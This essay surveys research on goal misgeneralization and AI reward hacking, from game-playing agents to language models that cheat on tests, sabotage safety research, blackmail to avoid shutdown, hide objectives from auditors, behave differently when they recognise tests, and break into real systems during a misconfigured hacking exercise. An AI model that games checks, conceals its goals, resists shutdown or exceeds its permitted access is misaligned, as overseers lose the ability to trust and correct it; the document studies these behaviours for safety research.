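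In another maze, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. In 102 trials, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to it. That was a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training had distinguished the two.

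Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some in one stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes absent from training. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

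Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. Some shapes and colors also mattered more than others, so inferring a general rule from one pair of objects would be unwise. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between identical runs.

They also found that goals from the first stage persisted after the second. Their explanation is that an object's value to the agent is roughly the sum of the values of its features, and that training raises a target's value only until it reaches a certain level. Suppose that level is 10 and, more simply than in their model, that all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 5 each. If the next target is a black cross, its shape already supplies 5, so training adds only 2.5 to each of its features:

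| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After further training on a black cross | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |

The agent now reaches black crosses reliably, but it would choose a red cross if it saw both. As long as only black crosses appear, its old preference does no harm and nobody can detect it.

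In the last of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Keys were probably easier to learn about than chests because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

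### Agents that change their own surroundings

In these games, the researchers created the separating cases by rearranging the levels. Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can also create such cases itself. In one of their games, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. They trained an agent in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting, and then let it play for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and got fewer apples as a result.

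The rules hadn't changed, but the surroundings were benign only while the monsters survived, and the agent itself killed them off. No number of 25-step tests would have revealed this problem, but training in 100-step games fixed it.

In another game, the agent earned points by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first it was so clumsy that getting faster always earned it more points. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. The proxy, cutting trees faster, had been harmless because the agent was bad at pursuing it. The agent recovered only because a few trees could still grow back, and it never recovered in versions of the game where they could not.

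Shah and colleagues found their next example in an existing agent that other researchers had trained to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often went ahead in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed that one too. The agent then did far worse than one moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

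When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did much less damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) generalizes from this kind of contrast. If an agent plans toward the wrong goal, improving its understanding of the world can make the results worse, so measures that normally help a model cope with new situations may backfire.

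### Varied training levels as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to include training cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere, even near the start.

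In other games, 2% separating levels may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar games and varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the agents kept following the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of the games (a maze with cheese usually in the corner and a version of keys and chests) and about 1% in the third.

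As with rare hazards in the self-driving example, mistakes in the few levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal barely lower the average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that because training rarely finds the best policy (rule for choosing actions), it may produce one that follows the proxy.

They instead judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and the most it could have earned. An opposing program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program keeps choosing such levels even if they were originally rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst possible regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score will be within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels it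 later meets.

Real training only approximates this. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were separating, and ordinary training did not. The most advanced method worked in all three games even with 1 separating level in 100,000, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is usually unavailable. When this was replaced with an estimate based on the agent's best score so far, the same method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the regret there.

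If the program could edit levels to separate the proxy from the intended goal, the agent could learn the intended goal even when none of the original levels separated them. Developers would then not need to guess the proxy in advance, but they would still need a simulator that could produce the unusual levels and a reward that was correct in them.

Another approach is to use an agent whose rules people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple questions about what is in front of it. During training, the target was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the target, and tests with a moved target or moved lava confirmed this. A later policy solved the randomized levels. The example supports reading a policy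 before relying on it, but the first agent got stuck when the target or lava moved, so by Shah and colleagues' standard it had lost its competence and was not pursuing a different goal.

### Luck in the training run

In CoinRun, repeated training runs produced the same proxy, so an agent that learned to move right was not the product of an unlucky training run. In other cases, identical methods produce models that differ in important ways.

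D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the model's initial settings. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers then gave them stress tests, such as pixelated or low-contrast versions of the images. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

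| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also did little to predict its score on the altered ones. A developer who trained a single copy and tested it only on ordinary images would not know whether it was one of the better or worse copies on altered images. BiT was much more accurate in the stress tests, but its copies still varied.

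D'Amour and colleagues call a training method *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on ordinary tests. They illustrate the problem with the early stages of an epidemic. If each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, cases initially grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.8 with D = 2 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a rate of 0.3 per day. But in the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, about 8% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second. A program's forecast can depend on the value of D where it happened to start its search.

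They distinguish this from failures that the training data encourages. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in the images used to train one skin cancer detector. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so a model needed them to get the best score, and every well-trained copy could be expected to rely on them. Retraining with a new seed would not help in that case, but it might when several models score equally well and only some rely on a shortcut.

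Most of these results concern accuracy, and a model that is bad at recognizing pixelated images is not necessarily pursuing a proxy. D'Amour and colleagues came closer to showing pursuit of a proxy when they trained 100 versions of a small language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but they relied on a gender stereotype to very different degrees. The correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

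An even closer comparison is *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which small networks learn to classify sequences of parentheses. A network may learn to check whether the parentheses are properly nested, or only whether there are equal numbers of each kind. The sequence ")(" distinguishes the two rules because it has equal numbers but is not properly nested. The researchers varied the order of the training examples and used sequences like this to test which rule each network had learned.

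Developers might respond by training many copies and keeping the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether copies with "lucky" random seeds on one set of test images were also lucky on a second set. It measured how often a computer could prove that small changes to an image would not alter a model's answer. For models that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6%, so copies that did well on one set also did well on the other. For models trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, and some copies that did well on the first set did not do well on the second.

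Luck of this kind also affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that variation between seeds means researchers need more evidence to say that one medical imaging model is better than another.

### Whether a small agent has a goal

An agent that runs right in CoinRun may have no goal at all, only a habit of pressing certain buttons. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that we cannot objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal, either from its behavior or from its internal states.

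Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether a path is more probable if it came from an agent trying to reach some target or from a *device* following fixed rules for responding to what is in front of it. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves to resemble different kinds of failure, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that neither Langosco's group nor Shah's formally defines how low the reward must be for the behavior to count as goal misgeneralization.

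Shah and colleagues use "goal" in a weaker sense, as a summary of behavior. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. This kind of summary is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations, as "move right" did when the end wall became passable.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During its training, the cheese had always been in a small region at the top right. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. The agent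 tended to go for cheese that was nearby, so neither "find the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes what it had learned.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network responded to the cheese's location. Replacing these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence that agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, plan ahead internally, but leaves open whether agents generally learn to do so.

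So some small agents have internal states that work like a representation of a target, and others may not. In either case we can sort their successes by kind of luck, because we only need to know why the agent's behavior led to the reward and what it would have done in a slightly different level. But a wrong description of the goal can mislead us about which levels are separating cases. For example, someone who thought the maze agent's goal was simply to reach the corner would expect it to fail in many mazes where it finds the cheese.

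### From games to larger models

These experiments can show what causes a failure because the experimenter controls when the proxy and the goal coincide. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and only the coin's position changed, so neither a badly chosen reward nor harder obstacles can explain why the agent ran past the coin. Researchers can also move the coin in different shares of the training levels to measure how much variety the agent needs.

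Because of that same control, the experiments give little evidence of how often such coincidences arise when nobody arranges them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. They suggest estimating how often a feature that never varied in training causes this kind of failure when it changes. A game with a coin and a wall has few such features to check. A model used in the real world has learned from data in which far more features stayed the same, and its developers may not think to vary the one that would cause a failure.

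With larger models, researchers may not even know whether the training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed among themselves, and Shah and colleagues did not reach a conclusion.

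## Experiments with language models

Researchers can avoid the kind of uncertainty that surrounds InstructGPT's feedback by training a model on tasks with known flaws. Programming tasks are convenient because researchers usually check programs with automatic tests, which a model may find a way to pass without solving the problem. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, the model can make the program exit before any test has run, so that none can fail. The intended goal is to solve the problem, and the proxy is to pass the tests. When the tests are sound, the same program achieves both. A task whose tests the model can cheat is a separating case.

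### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a model about reward hacks, either by training it on synthetic documents describing them or by putting hints in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that could be beaten with these hacks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of misconduct to many others *emergent misalignment*.

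The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's misconduct fell to zero in chat-like tests. In some *agentic* tests, where the model carries out a task instead of just answering, up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained. For instance, if the model had sabotaged 20% of tasks before the safety training, it could still have sabotaged up to 14% afterward.

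*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but according to Dubiński and colleagues its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. The proposed explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and permission to cheat breaks that association.

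Other teams have had mixed success in reproducing these results with openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments on four models from two families, Olmo and GPT-OSS. All four learned to cheat in at least some conditions, but how much they misbehaved elsewhere varied widely. In one agentic test, the model learns that a system for detecting misaligned AI is about to be deployed, and it can use blackmail to stop this. In another, it assists traders at a firm that will expand its use of AI if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can fabricate evidence that one did. The table gives the rates of misconduct in some of the runs where models learned to cheat.

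| Model, and how it learned about the tricks | General questions | Questions about alignment | Stopping the detector | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, from its prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 7B, from documents | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, from both | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% |
| Olmo 32B, from documents | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, from both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

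A tester who asked these models only general questions would have found misconduct in fewer than 5% of answers. Cheating may not explain all the misconduct in the agentic tests, because a small Olmo model trained on the same tasks with the tricks disabled also became somewhat more prone to misconduct. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit in this study.

Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results with Llama 3.3 70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with an inoculation prompt, or on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, behaved about as well as models that never cheated.

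The size of the effect also depends on details that have little to do with motives. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates change with the questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behavior.

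### Whether chat tests were a benign environment

Anthropic's model had misbehaved in chat-like tests before its safety training, so those tests became a benign environment for it only afterward. In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin and left the agent unchanged, whereas here training changed the model until it no longer failed the same tests. Its good answers were not accidents, because the training had rewarded answers like them. But someone who got good advice from it in a chat might have seen sabotage if she had given it a task instead. If people use such a model for both chats and tasks, its good conduct in chats involves environmental luck.

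The same gap has also arisen unintentionally. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was incomplete safety training, rather than some part of training that had encouraged the behavior. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This was enough while people mostly used the models for chatting, but agentic use brought situations that the training had not covered. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

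*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions that developers make when they rely on such training. The first is that the model will still behave well when it is given tools, meaning software that lets it act, and the second is that it will still behave well in the real situations it meets. A chat test can't support either assumption if the model acts differently when it has tools.

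Dubiński and colleagues made the boundary between good and bad behavior easier to study. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When they changed a bored user's road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It also gave bad advice on making money in the maritime industry, a topic unrelated to recipes. The user on the road trip is in a position like Henry's, although most answers about fishing trips were harmless too.

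The boundary can also depend on something as trivial as the format of the requested answer. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and examples of insecure computer code. Diluting the insecure code hid its effect from standard tests but did not remove it. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% after training with 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training with 90%.

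Training on good examples afterwards worked better but did not remove the misalignment completely. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the Python format, the rate was about ten times as high, though only 0.41%. A tester who did not know about the insecure code would have had no reason to try that format.

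Inoculation prompting can leave a similar gap. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless examples mixed with a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as those answers. When the training included the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies of the model rarely or never did this afterwards. But they did it nearly every time the prompt appeared again, and sometimes even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

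This may overstate the problem for Anthropic, whose model learned from its own outputs and wrote out its reasoning during training. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately in models that had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and found that each reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. When the inoculation prompt appeared again, a model trained on its own outputs gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's outputs. In a different model, adding reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

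### A model trained to exploit its graders

A proxy can remain hidden even when auditors are looking for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score answers in place of human raters. The model also learned to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model, and the methods they developed informed later audits of production models.

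One of the supposed flaws was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. A model that exploits this flaw can still give a good answer when a user asks for a brownie recipe. A request for French onion soup is a separating case, because adding chocolate would make the recipe worse. The model's brownie recipe is therefore environmentally lucky if the user could just as easily have asked for soup.

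In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 such flaws. They then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited more of the flaws. They left out pairs in which any of five chosen flaws could apply, but this second stage of training still made the model exploit those five more often.

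The model had learned about the five flaws from the documents, but nobody had rewarded it for exploiting them. This suggests that it had learned something more general, such as giving whatever answer a reward model would prefer, rather than a list of habits. However, the result depended on the training method. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the five flaws less than before and showed little tendency to exploit new flaws that it read about in its prompt.

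Before the concealment training, an automated interrogator could easily get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards it almost never succeeded, even when told what to look for. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behavior. In Marks and colleagues' original study, these two indirect methods had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. An interrogation that finds no hidden objective is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, since training can teach a model to pass the interrogation without removing the objective.

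### When the action works but the explanation is wrong

A model can also give a false account of its behavior without any training in concealment. Chacón Sartori tested this in two settings. In one, models chose among 12 compiler directives (instructions that affect how a program runs) and received only indirect hardware measurements as feedback. In the other, they chose among 24 settings for training a neural network and could see directly whether training was going well. In each of a trial's ten rounds, the model stated a hypothesis and chose an action. Chacón Sartori counted the hypothesis as correct if the measurements changed as predicted.

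| Task | Actions that worked | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning neural networks | 60% | 90% |

The gap between actions and explanations differed by 61 percentage points between the two tasks (95% confidence interval 33.1 to 91.3). In one tuning round, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17.

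Since 72% of the actions on programs worked but only 41% of the hypotheses were correct, at least 31% of the actions worked despite an incorrect hypothesis. Chacón Sartori calls these successes lucky in Pritchard's sense and, in Sosa's terms, accurate but not *apt*, meaning that they did not come from competence.

An incorrect explanation does not prove that a success was accidental. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that a master craftsman may know where to strike the chisel without being able to say why, but argues that language models always produce a fluent explanation, which may have no connection to what they do. On this view, they lack a *basing relation*, in which an agent acts as it does because of the reasons it gives.

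Even so, if the models were following sound rules of thumb from their training text, their successes were not accidental. Some of the hypotheses may also have been better than they looked, because hardware measurements can miss a real mechanism. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the scores at 10 to 15 percentage points.

Two comparisons would help to show whether the models' successes came from skill or luck, without asking the models for their reasons. If directives chosen at random also worked 72% of the time, the models' choices would deserve no credit. If the models did much better than chance only on common processors, they would have a real but limited skill, and their successes would involve environmental luck wherever they could easily have been given an unusual processor instead.

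### Models that recognize tests

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded the internal activity of six openly available models as they processed prompts of both kinds. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds using only that activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would correctly identify the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability grows steadily with model size.

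A probe can find a distinction that has no effect on behavior. Golechha and colleagues looked for an effect by telling one of their cheating models that it was being tested. This reduced its misconduct more than asking it to behave well did. They are not confident in this result, because the differences were small and they tried only two models.

If a model behaves well in tests because it recognizes them, its good record is not a matter of luck. Its behavior matches what the testers want because of its own ability to recognize tests, not by accident. It also could not easily have failed, because it would have behaved just as well in any other test that it recognized.

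This is consistent with the case of the engineer who got a true answer because the assistant recognized that she would check it. She was lucky to be one of the few users who check, whereas a tester needs no such luck because every conversation she starts is a test. The tester's mistake is to treat her conversations as representative of other users' conversations.

A simple calculation shows how far off she could be. Let m be the rate at which the model misbehaves when it takes itself to be in ordinary use, r the share of tests it recognizes, and f the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests. If it never misbehaves in what it takes to be a test, then

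rate in testing = (1 − r) × m
rate in use = (1 − f) × m

With m at 10%, r at 90% and f at 20%, the model misbehaves in 1% of tests and 8% of real conversations. Luck plays a part in the real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. Its good behavior there depends on the mistake and would end if the model got better at telling tests from real conversations.

### Which remedy suits which kind of luck

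Developers can respond to these problems in different ways, depending on why the model behaved well.

| Why the model behaved well | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| An accident made a faulty answer come out right | Repeat the task without the accident, and reward sound answers instead of lucky results |
| The setting had few separating cases | Train on more kinds of situations, or keep the model in that setting |
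| A mistake concealed a bad goal | Change the goal, since correcting the mistake would make things worse |
| The model recognized a test | Make tests more like ordinary use, or look for evidence besides behavior |

Closing loopholes and inoculation prompting work at an earlier stage, by making it less likely that the model learns the wrong goal at all.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to fill the gap in Claude's safety training. The obvious one was to train on scenarios like those in the test, but about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. The team then tried conversations in which a *user* asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. These worked as well as the larger set with about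 one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behavior.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in a test similar to scenarios it had been trained on. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore make the test a benign environment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

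*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behavior can spread as broadly as bad behavior. The researchers replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Using the same conversations but rewarding only general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the benefit came from what the researchers rewarded and not just from the added variety in the data.

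In another version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. As in emergent misalignment, narrow training changed the model's behavior in situations very unlike those in the conversations, but here the behavior improved.

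The model might simply have become better at recognizing tests. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at the 16 evaluations based on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, though by only 3.6 points on average. They conclude that artificial test prompts do not explain the whole improvement, but they do not rule out evaluation awareness. The model also refused more requests, including 2.7% of everyday ones compared with 1.5% before. Refusals do not account for the gains, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

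The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends varying the kinds of decisions in training and the circumstances in which they arise. For example, developers could train a model on whether to help a user copy the model outside the company's control, instead of hoping that good behavior in chats will carry over. According to the essay, this could backfire if most of a model's training rewards seeking power and a little training at the end teaches it to say that it is only a helpful assistant. A model that reasons well may conclude that the last lesson was false.

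How much variety is enough is an open question. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a theory of how many objectives a model must be trained on to do well on related new ones. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the new objectives relate to the training objectives, so developers still have to judge which new situations resemble those in training.

### Looking for a motive inside the model

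A model's internal activity may differ under two motives even if its behavior is the same. Sheshadri and colleagues examined their model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into many features. One feature responded to the documents describing the flaws and also became active when the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a movie, quoting a country's population or adding a needless decimal place. These habits have little in common except that the documents said reward models score them highly, so the feature is evidence that they share a cause, which the interrogations had failed to reveal.

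It is weaker evidence about what that cause is. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not know whether finding it would have led auditors to the objective. A feature can also accompany a behavior without producing it. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the movie recommendations and the decimal places disappear together. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they changed a maze agent's route by altering the channels that tracked the cheese.

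Jose and Stastny tested what a model had learned in another way, by training it further and seeing what changed. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. Earlier research had found that beliefs implanted this way often look like real knowledge inside the model.

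If the model had fully absorbed the idea, learning to cheat should not have led to other misconduct. Instead, the model misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. However, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did lead models to express those views after they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create new associations more easily than they can replace old ones. The model's favorable remarks about cheating had not revealed that the old association remained.

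## Incidents and reviews of models in use

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems while working on what their prompts described as a simulation. A faulty test environment had accidentally produced separating cases, like those researchers created deliberately by moving the coin in CoinRun.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. Each began as a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure hacking skill, so they turn off the safeguards that would stop a released model from attempting them. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside company had built the environments, and a misconfiguration gave the models access. None of the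 prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in PyPI, a public repository, and entered a company's database | Time ran out |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, and broke into an unrelated system while looking for it | It recognized a real company and stopped |
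| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional one of nearly the same name, and downloaded and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by mistake, tried to give up, and then broke into an outsider's machine | It used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process |

A model in such an exercise could aim to get the flag while leaving everything outside the exercise alone, which is presumably what Anthropic intended, or it could aim to get the flag by any means that works. In a sealed environment, both goals lead to the same actions because the model cannot harm anything outside it.

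So the same conduct would have hurt nobody if the exercises had been truly isolated. It might even have earned full marks, since Anthropic thinks publishing the package may have been the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise. A long record of harmless exercises could not have shown which goal a model had.

Mythos 5's run also did less harm than it could have. Fifteen outside systems installed its package, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software in closed test systems to check it. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Other people's precautions, rather than anything Mythos 5 did, limited the damage, so this part of the outcome was mostly intervening luck.

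### What the models made of the evidence

Here, "believed" is shorthand for what a model wrote in its reasoning, how it answered questions and how it acted. These did not always match.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. At one point it wrote that PyPI seemed real and that publishing the package there would then be wrong, but in its next step it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified what it saw as real in only 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest.

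The comparison is a little unfair to the model in the incident, because its prompt had said that it had no internet access. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each sign of reality was five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the odds would still be about 20 to 1 in favor of a simulation. After three independent signs they would be

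99 / (5 × 5 × 5) ≈ 0.8 to 1

and the real internet would be the better guess. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and met far more than three signs. They may not have been independent, however, since a simulation elaborate enough to include one convincing website would probably include many.

Other results are harder to explain by the model's trust in the prompt. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time soon after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came as a private note that operators would not read (27%, against 13%).

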